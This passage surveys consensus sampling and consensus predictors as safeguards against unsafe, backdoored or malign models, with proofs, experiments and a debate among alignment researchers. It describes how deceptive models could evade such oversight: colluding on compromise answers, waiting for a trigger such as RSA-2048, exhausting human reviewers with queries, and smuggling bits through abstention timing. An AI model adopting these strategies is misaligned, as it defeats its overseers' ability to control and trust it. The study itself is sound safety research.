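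When model 1 strongly favors A and model 2 strongly favors B, the two lowest probabilities for each harmless answer are zero, so the algorithm never accepts A or B. It still accepts X 0.3 percent of the time. Over ten attempts, it has a 1 percent chance of returning X and otherwise abstains, whereas the median rule returns X every time.

### Why the risk is limited

Write $f(y)$ for the average of all $k$ probabilities and $g(y)$ for the average of the $s$ lowest. One attempt draws $y$ with probability $f(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/f(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability

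$$f(y)\cdot\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}=g(y).$$

An unsafe model therefore gains nothing by proposing a harmful response more often than the safe models do, because the acceptance rate falls to match. Since there are at most $R$ attempts, the total probability $q(y)$ of returning $y$ is at most $R\,g(y)$. And the $s$ lowest probabilities can't have a higher average than the probabilities from any other choice of $s$ models. If $S$ is the set of the $s$ safest models, adding up over all the unsafe responses gives

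$$q(U)\ \le\ R\sum_{y\in U}g(y)\ \le\ R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U).$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This inequality holds for every set $U$ at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. With $s=1$ and $R=1$, the algorithm returns each response with the lowest probability that any model gives it. Cohen and colleagues apply the same formula to their top set, but their algorithm makes a query where this one abstains.

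Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can do better on both abstention and worst-case risk. Any different rule with the same abstention rate must give some response more probability than consensus sampling does. The $s$ models that assign that response the lowest probabilities might be the safe ones, and then the rule's risk relative to theirs is higher than consensus sampling's.

The guaranteed limit is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is useful only if that risk is tiny. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gives the example of a model that users can trick into harmful answers about 5 percent of the time. Ten times that is a limit of 50 percent, which is little help. But a safe model should almost never write a hidden message or plant a vulnerability on purpose, so ten times that risk is still very small. Similarly, an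 attacker who wants to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular prompt) has to plant it in more than $k-s$ models, whereas some jailbreak prompts already work on many models.

### One safe model for safety, a safe majority for answers

The proof works for any $s$, including 1, so a single safe model is enough to limit the risk, but not to ensure that the system answers. With $s=1$, any one model can block a response by giving it zero probability. With four models and $s=2$, two unsafe models can do the same, since their zeros are the two lowest probabilities.

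To rule this out, the safe models must be a majority and must overlap. Suppose there are $a=k-s$ unsafe models, fewer than $s$, and take any $a+1$ of the safe ones. Only $a$ models can rank above the $s$th-lowest probability for a response, so at least one of the chosen models is at or below that level. The $s$th-lowest probability is therefore at least as high as the minimum among the chosen models. Since $g(y)$ is at least $1/s$ of the $s$th-lowest probability, adding up over all responses shows that each attempt succeeds with a probability $Z$ of at least $\Delta/s$, where $\Delta$ is the overlap of the chosen models. The chance of abstaining is then

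$$(1-Z)^R\ \le\ \left(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^{R}.$$

For three models with $s=2$ and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones, the limit on the abstention rate after $R$ attempts is $0.9^R$. The ensemble could still abstain 35 percent of the time after ten attempts. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes 44 attempts, and the risk limit is then 44 times the average risk of the two safe models. If they cause a harm once in a million responses, the ensemble may cause it up to 44 times in a million. The theorem guarantees nothing about a harm they cause once in 20 responses, because the limit on its probability is then above 1.

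Setting $s$ too high is dangerous. If the designer chooses $s=2$ but two of the three models are unsafe and always answer X, the only answer the algorithm can return is X. The theorem still holds, but one of the "two safest models" is now always harmful. A lower $s$ protects against more unsafe models, but fewer of them are then needed to force an abstention.

### Overlap in long responses

Small differences in style can make the overlap between long texts tiny. Suppose two safe models each make 1,000 independent choices between the same two synonyms, and one picks the first synonym 60 percent of the time while the other picks it 40 percent of the time. Their overlap is 80 percent on each choice but less than two in a billion on the whole text. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on copyright protection that found very little overlap even between models trained by the same method. They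 add that real models may overlap more than independent choices would suggest, since a model that has used one punctuation style for half a page will probably continue with it.

Models have fewer harmless ways to disagree when answers are short and tightly specified, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models toward one standard way of responding. A small model that people trust not to hide anything could write the answer, with larger models supplying short hints or checking the result. They also consider multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the risk limit by $2^L$. They argue that an adversary who can't see the safe models' probabilities may have trouble exploiting the higher limit.

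### What an adversary can communicate

The same mathematics limits how much information the unsafe models can smuggle into a response. Imagine that the algorithm first draws $R$ responses from the safe models alone, and an adversary then picks one of them or chooses abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind reproduces the behaviour of consensus sampling exactly, whatever the unsafe models do. The adversary has $R+1$ options, so its choice carries at most

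$$\log_2(R+1)\ \text{bits}.$$

With 44 attempts, the limit is about 5.5 bits. Abstention counts as one of the options, so the limit covers Demski's worry that a malign hypothesis could send signals by blocking the output. Even with $R=1$, the adversary may be able to send one bit by controlling whether the system answers.

This limit applies to each prompt separately. Across 1,000 prompts with 44 attempts each, the adversary could in principle send about 5,500 bits, or nearly 700 bytes, which is enough for a paragraph of plain text. The risk of harmful responses builds up over repeated use in the same way.

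### Tests on images and language models

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts. It abstained 37 percent of the time with $R=1$ and never with $R=4$. This fits the formula, since if each attempt fails 37 percent of the time, all four would fail about 2 percent of the time. The algorithm produced no unsafe output, but with only 30 prompts, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of unsafe outputs is 12 percent. The adversary was deliberately simple, so the test is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform against one that plans around the acceptance rule.

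In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on language models. In one, they trained two models to end every response with a joke, but taught one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, despite having 64 attempts at each. Almost every complete response began with a prefix that the other model would hardly ever use, so the algorithm rejected the whole response, including both the joke and the useful answer.

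In another test, Narang and colleagues trained models both to classify short user requests by intent and to answer medical questions. Some models learned from harmful medical advice and others from sound advice. Each ensemble had four models, and consensus sampling had 20 attempts per request. With $s=1$, it answered about 90 percent of the classification requests, and 87 to 89 percent of those answers were correct. But it answered only one or two of the 80 medical requests in each ensemble. None of those answers was harmful, but there were too few to estimate the rate of harm reliably. The overlap argument predicts this difference between the tasks, since the classifications were short and had a fixed format while the medical answers were free text.

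When only one of the four models had learned to give harmful advice, the researchers also tried $s=3$. Consensus sampling then answered 78 of the 80 medical requests, and one answer was harmful. By itself, the badly trained model gave harmful advice in 39 of 80 answers. The other three did so about 4 percent of the time, so with 20 attempts the theorem guarantees only a harm rate of at most 83 percent, far above the rate observed here.

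### Answering when consensus sampling would abstain

Because a system that often declines to answer is hard to sell, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, which they first released in December 2025. It runs the same $R$ attempts but never abstains. It records the rejected responses and their acceptance probabilities, and if every attempt fails, it enters a "trace phase". In this phase, it shortlists up to $s$ rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, then returns the one for which the $k-s$ highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

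The price is an extra term in the risk limit. Cui and colleagues show that the risk is at most

$$R\,\mu(U)+(1-Z)^R\rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. They argue that the second term becomes negligible as $R$ grows. That is true for a fixed $Z$, but if $Z$ is one in a billion, it would take billions of attempts, and more attempts also increase the first term.

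The trace phase can do very badly, as in the example where model 1 strongly favors A and model 2 strongly favors B. A and B have acceptance probabilities of zero, while X, the harmful answer, has 0.3 percent. X therefore makes the shortlist if it comes up at all, and it wins the final comparison because model 3 assigns it a probability of 100 percent. The probability that X comes up at least once in ten attempts is 98 percent, so Reliable Consensus Sampling would return it 98 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the original algorithm.

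Cui and colleagues report much better results in simulations. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of safety prompts, and altered these distributions to represent unsafe models. They count an answer as safe if a safe model produced it. The "unsafe" columns below show what remains after subtracting the safe answers and abstentions they report.

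| Unsafe models | Original: safe | Original: abstains | Original: unsafe | Reliable: safe | Reliable: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% | 82.88% | 17.12% |
| Half | 15.83% | 72.52% | 11.65% | 81.49% | 18.51% |
| Colluding | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% | 67.90% | 32.10% |

Among the answers each method gives, those from Reliable Consensus Sampling are more likely to come from a safe model. The difference is largest when the unsafe models collude by giving very low probabilities to safe responses. But Reliable Consensus Sampling also gives more unsafe answers in total, about twice as many in the first and last rows. Whether it is an improvement depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a harmful answer. The trade may be worthwhile for a homework chatbot, but not for a system where one wrong answer could be catastrophic.

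Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise that flips a coin after $R$ failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. Another variant learns from feedback. If someone later judges an answer unsafe, it finds the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using that model on similar tasks. In their simulations, about 90 percent of the models it singled out were unsafe. However, this variant can't respond to the undetectable harms that motivated consensus sampling, because it relies on someone recognizing the harm.

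### Agreement one token at a time

Narang and colleagues apply consensus to each token instead of the whole response. They train one model on each supplier's data, combine the models' probabilities for the next token, choose a token and repeat. They then train a single new model on the resulting text, so that users don't have to run the whole ensemble. With the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models, the new model ended 301 of 320 responses with a joke and never used either prefix. The ensemble could leave out an opening on which its models differed and still keep what they had in common.

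Their simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any model gives to each token and rescales. Like the median rule, it can make a token with very little support likely if the models agree on nothing else. A more cautious rule is based on how training changed each model from their common starting point. If training raised a token's probability in every model, or lowered it in every model, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it uses the starting model's probability. It then rescales the results. A third rule needs the support of only three of the four models. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 80 medical requests under each rule, compared with a single model trained on all the data.

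| Method | One of four models badly trained | Two of four | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Lowest probability | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Smallest shared change | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Three of four agree | 1 | 13 | 36 |

The three-of-four rule is the best of these when one model is badly trained and the worst when three are, because the badly trained models can then meet the threshold by themselves. The smallest-shared-change rule performs well throughout, but it relies on a starting model that was already fairly safe, giving only one harmful answer in 80. None of the token rules has a limit like the one for consensus sampling, because they all rescale instead of abstaining.

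Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer a guarantee for text generation. They train models on separate portions of the data, have them vote on each token, and calculate how many poisoned training examples an attacker would need to force a particular harmful token. Narang and colleagues object that a malicious supplier could corrupt every example it provides, so a limit on the number of poisoned examples doesn't fit their problem. Narang and colleagues' own method has a related weakness, since one supplier posing as several could create the agreement the method checks for. They have not tested it against suppliers who know the consensus rule and design their data to get past it.

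## How many requests for help an adversary can force

Even if a malign hypothesis can't determine a consensus predictor's answer, it can prevent the predictor from answering and force a query to the demonstrator. Each query takes some of the demonstrator's time, but it also eliminates any hypothesis that ruled out the right answer. The total time needed to keep the predictor safe therefore depends on how many malign hypotheses there are and how many each query eliminates.

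### One dissenter at every decision

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case where the number of requests for help is as high as it can be. There are $N$ hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator, and one of them is correct. The learner faces $N$ decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer. At each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis is the only one to disagree with the correct answer. Here is an example with $N=4$, in which the correct answer is always 1.

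| Decision | Correct hypothesis | Wrong A | Wrong B | Wrong C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, one hypothesis disagrees with the other three. The learner has no way to determine which column is correct, so it can't distinguish decision 2, where the dissenting hypothesis is right, from the other decisions, where it is wrong. It has to query whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree. In this example it needs only two queries, because the second eliminates both B and C. If the shared error came last, it would need three, and with $N$ hypotheses it may need $N-1$. Cohen pointed out that the decisions aren't perfectly symmetrical, since hypotheses are eliminated along the way, but he agreed with the conclusion.

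If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the correct one has weight $w=1/N$, so the number of queries grows as $1/w$, while the mixture's error bound grows only as $\log(1/w)$. With a million hypotheses, the learner may have to make 999,999 queries. A majority vote would make at most one mistake over the sequence, but that mistake would be catastrophic.

An adversary can force at most $N-1$ queries from a learner that starts with $N$ hypotheses and discards every one that fails. As *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* explains, each time the learner abstains and queries, it gets an answer that at least one surviving hypothesis got wrong.

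Christiano's case requires hypotheses that are wrong in one place and right nearly everywhere else, and some classes of hypotheses don't contain any. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) defines a related measure of a class, called the star number. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a central hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that disagrees with the central one on that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set.

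*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a star number of 2 for hypotheses that answer "yes" above some cutoff and "no" below it, because moving the cutoff past a distant input also changes the answer for every input in between. It gives an infinite star number for straight lines that divide a plane in two. The star number is also infinite for computer programs, since anyone can add a rule to a sound program that changes its output at a single step.

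### Trading queries for mistakes

A learner that may make a few mistakes needs far fewer queries. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, cite a result that with $N$ hypotheses and $k$ permitted mistakes, a learner can get by with

$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}$$

abstentions. For a million hypotheses, this is 2,000 abstentions with one permitted mistake, 300 with two and 60 with five.

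A simple rule achieves the figure of 2,000. The learner abstains when there are at least 1,000 hypotheses on each side of a disagreement. Each of these abstentions eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 1,000 of them. When one side is smaller than that, the learner gives the majority's answer. If the answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are left, so abstaining at every later disagreement adds fewer than 1,000 abstentions. This learner makes at most one mistake, but in Christiano's case an adversary chooses which one, so it could be the catastrophic one.

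*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which the adversary adds inputs to a stream of ordinary ones instead of controlling hypotheses. The learner always receives correct labels. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

Suppose the adversary fixes its plan in advance and the learner doesn't know how the ordinary inputs are distributed. Over $T$ steps, the learner can limit its mistakes to the order of $T^{c}$ and its needless abstentions to the order of $d\,T^{1-c}$, for any $c$ from 0 up to but not including 1. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of hypotheses is. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do substantially better. With $d=1$ and a million steps,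 a learner could keep both numbers around 1,000 by choosing $c=1/2$. If it had to keep its mistakes below a fixed number however long it ran, it might abstain needlessly on a constant fraction of steps.

A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs does much better. It makes at most 48 mistakes in the million steps and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. But 48 mistakes are far too many if each could be a catastrophe.

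In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) judge a learner by its chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe. They prove that in general, a learner whose rate of queries falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual setting, where mistakes are recoverable, both the rate of queries and the extra risk of catastrophe can approach zero as $T$ grows.

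Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. Under that assumption, a learner can overrule a hypothesis that predicts an isolated exception among familiar situations. It would still need help if a malign hypothesis made its first bad prediction in a situation unlike any the mentor had dealt with.

### Kosoy's margin rule

The rule in which surviving hypotheses vote by prior weight was Kosoy's answer to Christiano's case. It rests on four assumptions:

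- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, so the designer can discard every lighter hypothesis at the start.
- The malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$.
- A predictor that uses only hypotheses that aren't malign is safe.
- Querying the user instead of answering never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

The predictor queries only when both answers still have support and neither leads by more than $\varepsilon$.

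To count the queries, let $P$ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses. At a query, the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the heavier side has at most $(P+\varepsilon)/2$. Only one side survives the answer, so the new total $P'$ satisfies

$$P'-\varepsilon\ \le\ \tfrac12\,(P-\varepsilon).$$

Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which the total exceeds $\varepsilon$. The total starts at no more than 1, so after about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries it is at most $2\varepsilon$. From then on, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis, and every hypothesis has a weight of at least $\delta$, so there can be at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$ more. The total number of queries is at most about

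$$\log_2\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

Kosoy gave the same count, except for the factor of 2, and Christiano agreed that it settled the matter for deterministic demonstrators. Apart from the logarithm, the number of queries depends only on $\varepsilon/\delta$, the ratio of the malign weight to the least weight the truth may have. It no longer depends on the truth's weight relative to all the other hypotheses, most of which are mistaken rather than malign.

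Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-50}$ and $\delta$ is $2^{-60}$, so $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{10}$. The first term is 50 and the second is 2,048, so the predictor needs at most about 2,100 queries. Answering one a minute would take a person about 35 hours.

Now suppose $\delta$ is $2^{-150}$, so that the ratio is $2^{100}$. The first term is still 50, but the second is about $2.5\times10^{30}$. Answering that many queries at a billion a second would take 80 trillion years. Any predictor would run for far fewer steps than that, so the bound would allow it to query at every step.

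An adversary could probably force more queries if the demonstrator's behaviour involved chance, because a malign hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly instead of giving a plainly wrong answer. Christiano expected the number of queries to depend on the square of the ratio. In the first example, the ratio is about a thousand, so its square is about a million. Cohen warned that extending the result to random behaviour might not be straightforward, since probabilities that shrink toward zero can still add up to infinity. His theorem for the top-set learner covers random behaviour, but its limit on queries grows much faster as the truth's weight falls.

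### How large is the ratio?

Christiano estimated that a correct model of a person probably has a prior weight $w$ of less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, so a learner that needs $1/w$ queries would need far too many. Cohen replied that such a learner would need far fewer in practice. If its first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as observations keep ruling out large shares of these hypotheses, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about an initial run of queries. They contrast it with an extreme case like Christiano's, in which a different model disagrees at each step, so each query barely raises the weight of the truth.

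Cohen wasn't convinced that the logarithmic phase would ever end. If it did, he thought, the remaining rivals would be hypotheses that could predict correctly but were erring on purpose. The number of queries would then depend on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight. He thought it was acceptable for the number of queries to be proportional to that ratio.

Christiano thought the number of requests might be ruinous. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. He gave significant probability to the malign model having at least $2^{100}$ times the intended model's prior weight. He also argued that the logarithmic phase must end if there are any malign hypotheses, because a competent one would probably err less than once in any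 feasible period of training.

Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter than a malign one, because a malign model should contain the intended model and also has to decide when to err. Christiano replied that a short program can contain a longer one, for example by generating it and then running it, as a decompressor does. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, consensus would be unnecessary, because a designer could use the shortest model that fit the data.

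Cohen then pointed out that the ratio alone doesn't determine the number of queries, since a single malign hypothesis can force only one, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that adding spare bits to a malign model 100 bits shorter than the truth would produce about $2^{100}$ variants no longer than the truth. Cohen accepted this. But if the spare bits do nothing, the variants all err at the same step and a single query eliminates them. To force more queries, the spare bits have to change the step at which the model errs.

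Kosoy at first thought that a very high ratio would mean we were almost certainly living in a malign simulation, which would be a bigger problem than the predictor, but she later withdrew that argument. She also sketched a prior that might lower the ratio. It draws a model of physics from Solomonoff's prior, then passes the output through a randomly chosen finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. The automaton serves as the bridge rules. Because the prior allows for large automata from the start, simulators would gain little from having simpler bridge rules.

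Christiano worried that a giant universe that performs every possible computation could exploit this by having the automaton pick out the computation it needed. Kosoy replied that the chance of drawing the necessary automaton falls much faster than $2^{-n}$ as the number of states $n$ grows, so the trick would lose more weight than it saved. Christiano still feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because attackers from universes that a flawed prior favours would tend to share its bias and aim at other universes like their own. Such a flaw would raise $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ together and leave their ratio roughly unchanged.

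### A budget of a billion queries

Suppose the operators will answer at most a billion queries and face a billion competent malign hypotheses. Christiano argued that they should then expect a loss at least as large as the one the billionth-best opportunity for treachery would cause. If they lost less, one of those opportunities must have gone unguarded, and some malign hypothesis made a mistake by not taking it.

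He adjusted the argument for a predictor whose queries are partly random. With two billion malign hypotheses and a billion queries, at least one of the two billion best moments to attack must have at most a one-half chance of being queried. A malign hypothesis that errs at that moment does, in expectation, at least half the damage of a successful error there. More queries would push the attackers toward less valuable moments, but the operators would need to cover every moment when an error could be disastrous.

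Cohen objected that, in his algorithm, the operators don't have to work out which moments are dangerous and save their queries for them. The malign hypotheses make their predictions first, and any disagreement with a sound hypothesis in the top set then triggers a query. As long as someone always answers, a malign hypothesis can't find a moment when its disagreement would go unchecked. He also measured the burden of queries by the long-run share of steps that have one, not by the total, so a billion queries in a trillion steps would count as one step in a thousand.

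Christiano's argument therefore applies only if the queries can run out. They could run out even without a formal budget if the operators lost patience and raised the threshold for the top set. Cohen doubted that malign hypotheses would deliberately exhaust the operators' patience, since each would sacrifice itself for the benefit of those that waited. He also expected many of them to err at the same especially valuable moments, so that one query would eliminate a whole group. Christiano replied that if the chance of discovery at such a moment were 99.99 percent, a competent hypothesis would choose a quieter one. Coordination among malign hypotheses therefore affects both the number of queries and the safety of the answers.

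### Asking at the worst moment

Kosoy assumes that asking for help is always safe, though she remarked that people should question this assumption. Demski rejects it because a malign hypothesis could force a request when the human would answer poorly or when the interruption itself would do harm. His example, which he calls silly, is a self-driving car that hands over control just as it needs to swerve to avoid a crash. He says nobody should use such a system for split-second decisions, but every request affects the world somehow, and a malign hypothesis needs to find only one moment when the effect is disastrous.

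Cohen's first reply was that an imitation learner copies whatever the demonstrator does when called upon. If a person who takes the wheel at the last second would crash, the learner will predict a crash and cause one by itself, whether or not it makes a query, so the malign hypothesis adds nothing to the danger. This answers the objection about malign hypotheses, but a car driven by such a learner would be very unsafe.

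To solve the problem with the car, Cohen proposed warning the driver in advance. The system can look a few steps ahead to check whether it is likely to need help. The driver, sitting in a simulator, starts to steer as if in control and takes over a few seconds later. The learner then imitates an alert driver instead of a startled one. There would be false alarms, but a small team could cover many cars.

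Demski asked whether the driver would always have to act as if they were driving. If not, a request for help could come while they were sipping a drink. He also doubted that the procedure could stop a malign hypothesis from ever exploiting it. Cohen thought a driver with five seconds to take in the situation would crash hardly more often than one who had been driving all along. But the system can give that warning only for disagreements it can foresee in likely circumstances. A malign hypothesis could wait for something unlikely, such as a child running into the road, when neither the system nor the driver would have five seconds.

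Kosoy answered that she would not put such systems in cars at all, and would use the first one only to help design a better AI. When Christiano asked what would happen if a great many systems stopped to ask for help at once, she answered similarly that people should begin with a single AI project that studies how to organize the world, instead of trying to supervise trillions of robots.

### No date when requests end

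People could deal with badly timed requests by keeping the system somewhere safe, with a person always on duty, until it no longer needed to ask. Demski argues that they would have no idea how long to wait. If the hypotheses are programs of at most $\ell$ bits and one of them is correct, the best general limit on when the others will have dropped out is the busy beaver function of $\ell$, which is the longest time that any halting program of that length can run.

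A malign hypothesis can wait that long by running a slow program in the background and behaving well until the program finishes. Even a short program can count to $10^{10^{10}}$ before it stops, and the busy beaver function eventually outgrows every computable function. Demski concludes that the system might need human help at any point in the future.

The busy beaver limit applies to when the last request comes, not to the number of requests. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) draws the same distinction for a learner that works through a list of hypotheses and always follows the first one that still fits. If the true hypothesis is in $m$th place, the learner may take arbitrarily long to reach it but makes at most $m-1$ errors on the way. According to the paper, the number of errors often matters more than the time taken. For a consensus predictor, the number of requests determines how much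 work the demonstrator does, but somebody has to stay on call as long as another request could come. Cohen thought this a small burden, because one person could be on call for many copies of the system.

### Requests as an output channel

Demski's main worry is that a malign hypothesis could use the timing of a request to send a message. In the fixed-ensemble example, the corresponding limit was $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per prompt. Here, a hypothesis that chooses one step out of a million before being removed conveys about 20 bits.

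Cohen doubted that anyone could do much harm with 20 bits. He asked Demski to imagine that a deeply wise agent had arranged for a request at step 469,712 (01110010101011010000 in binary). Even someone who trusted the agent completely, he argued, would struggle to work out what to do next. He didn't think even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction. He also suggested adding a one-in-a-million chance of a request at every step. Over a million steps, that would produce one random request on average, so a single request would no longer be a clear signal.

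Random requests would do little to obscure a message sent by many malign hypotheses acting together. If they controlled the timing of all 2,100 requests in the first example, and the requests fell within a million steps, the pattern could in principle carry almost 22,000 bits, or about 2,700 bytes. The ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$ therefore affects how much information the requests can carry as well as the demonstrator's workload. Cohen answered that any malign hypothesis that didn't share the plan could disrupt a coordinated message with a request of its own. Random requests also do nothing about requests that cause harm directly, like the one in the car.

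Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any channel. Cohen accepted this as a cautious assumption for choosing research directions, but not as a claim about the world. A 20-bit channel might be safe even if an unlimited one is not, and treating them alike ignores this possible difference. He said researchers should count it as a lot of progress if timing were the only remaining weakness.

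Demski said he would concede the point if the system made no requests at all. It could monitor the human constantly and decide only whether to use the data, so nobody outside could see when it needed help. But he added that the human would then have to keep driving the car forever.

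## Whether malign hypotheses would err together

If a sound hypothesis is in the top set, malign hypotheses can best exhaust the demonstrator by erring at different steps, because each error then triggers a separate query. If no sound hypothesis is there, they can cause a wrong prediction only by making the same error at the same step, because disagreement from any one of them would trigger a query instead. Agents inside the hypotheses might plan either pattern of errors. The hypotheses might also err together without planning to, because they share a fault.

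### Who would go first?

If malign hypotheses tried to wear out the operators' patience, the first to err would lose their weight, and only those that had waited could do any harm. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen compares the early ones to soldiers who storm the enemy and die so that those behind them can win, and asks which hypotheses would volunteer. Exhausting the demonstrator is a public good for malign hypotheses. They all benefit whether or not they helped, so each would rather leave the sacrifice to others.

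Christiano thought selfish hypotheses would spread out anyway, each erring when fewer others did. Cohen replied that competition can ruin everyone, as when firms cut prices until none makes a profit. Christiano answered that those firms have no other use for their machines, whereas a malign hypothesis can err at another time, like a firm that can sell in a country with fewer competitors. But erring when fewer others do is no safer for a malign hypothesis while a sound one is in the top set.

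The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked why intelligent deceptive models couldn't solve this kind of coordination problem. Cohen replied that the models act once and have no contact with each other, so they can't reward help or punish free riders. He added that some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating without contact, but only with agents whose cooperation depends on yours. Here a model would have to help everyone, including free riders, which certainly exist among the hypotheses because anyone can write one down.

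Hubinger pointed out that anyone can write down a cooperator too. Cohen agreed, but said that a program whose willingness to cooperate had to be written in would be longer, and so would have less prior weight. He also doubted that cooperators would win out over free riders, just as people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen lose it to people who pick it early.

All of this assumes that the hypotheses simulate something that can weigh its options. A program like Switch errs when its trigger condition is met, whatever the other hypotheses do. For such programs, the number of queries depends on how the prior divides its weight among different triggers, which arguments about incentives don't help to estimate.

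Another commenter suggested that malign models might sacrifice themselves for one another because they partly share goals. Suppose a model can either try to seize control itself, with a 0.1 percent chance of success, or guarantee that another deceptive model succeeds. It will prefer to help if it values the other model's success more than a thousandth as much as its own.

Cohen accepted that some models would reason this way, but expected them to have much less total weight. Agents in a simulated universe would probably place very little value on our world, whether we or some unrelated deceptive model ran it. That answer fits the simulators in Christiano's story better than it fits the commenter's case of huge neural networks that learn to imitate people and end up caring about our universe. Networks with similar training could easily have similar goals.

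### Waiting for the truth to drop out

Hubinger also proposed a plan that requires no sacrifice, in which the malign hypotheses copy the truth until it leaves the top set and then err together. But the proof for the top-set learner shows that copying the truth does nothing to push it out. Cohen's summary was that the truth never leaves if the threshold $\alpha$ is low enough, and leaves soon if $\alpha$ is too high. Until it leaves, the malign hypotheses predict as well as the truth does.

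Even when the top set lacks the true hypothesis, it offers some protection if it contains several malign ones. Cohen observed that malign hypotheses may share the strategy of predicting well and then erring at a valuable moment, but that hypotheses with different goals have to make different false predictions. For example, three malign hypotheses might control a payment system and each want the money sent to a different account. If each puts all its probability on its own account, the lowest probability for every account is zero, so the learner queries.

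They could avoid this by compromising. If each gave all three accounts a probability of one third, the lowest probability for each account would also be one third. These would add up to 1, so the learner would send the money to one of the accounts without a query. The three hypotheses wouldn't need to share a goal, but each would have to predict what the others will do, and the plan would fail if even one hypothesis in the top set didn't compromise.

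The malign hypotheses would also have to act at the same step. Hubinger's example of a trigger is the factoring of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to split into its prime factors. He used it to show why training may fail to expose a deceptive model, since the people training it can't fake the event. A public event like this could also let several malign hypotheses act at the same step without communicating, because they all receive the same history.

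### When failures have a common cause

Suppose each of five models gives an unsafe answer to 10 percent of requests. If their failures are independent, all five fail together with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 requests. Now suppose that half of each model's failures have a shared cause, such as a misleading passage in training data common to all five. All five models fail together on the 5 percent of requests where that cause is present. On the remaining requests, each fails independently about 5.3 percent of the time, which keeps its total failure rate at 10 percent.

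| | Independent failures | Half have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five are unsafe | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| All five are unsafe | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Requiring unanimity is more than 800 times as safe as following the majority if the models fail independently, but hardly any safer with the common cause, and then adding models doesn't help. Even if only 1 percent of each model's failures had a common cause, all five would fail together about once in 1,000 requests, 100 times the independent rate. A consensus predictor does somewhat better than the bottom row shows if the models fail in different ways, because different harmful answers block each other.

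Demski applies this to training. Suppose a training method has a 10 percent chance of producing a safe system, and a designer repeats it to get an ensemble with at least one safe member. If the runs are independent, ten of them give a 65 percent chance of success and 29 give 95 percent. But Demski thinks our uncertainty about whether a method produces safe systems is probably "almost entirely correlated" between runs. In the extreme case, either every run produces a safe system or none does, so the chance is still 10 percent after 10,000 runs.

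Kosoy had suggested applying the top-set idea to neural networks by training many networks from random starting points and treating them as the leading hypotheses. Hubinger replied that there is strong evidence that networks from the same basic training process behave very similarly, and that their differences are likely to shrink further as networks grow.

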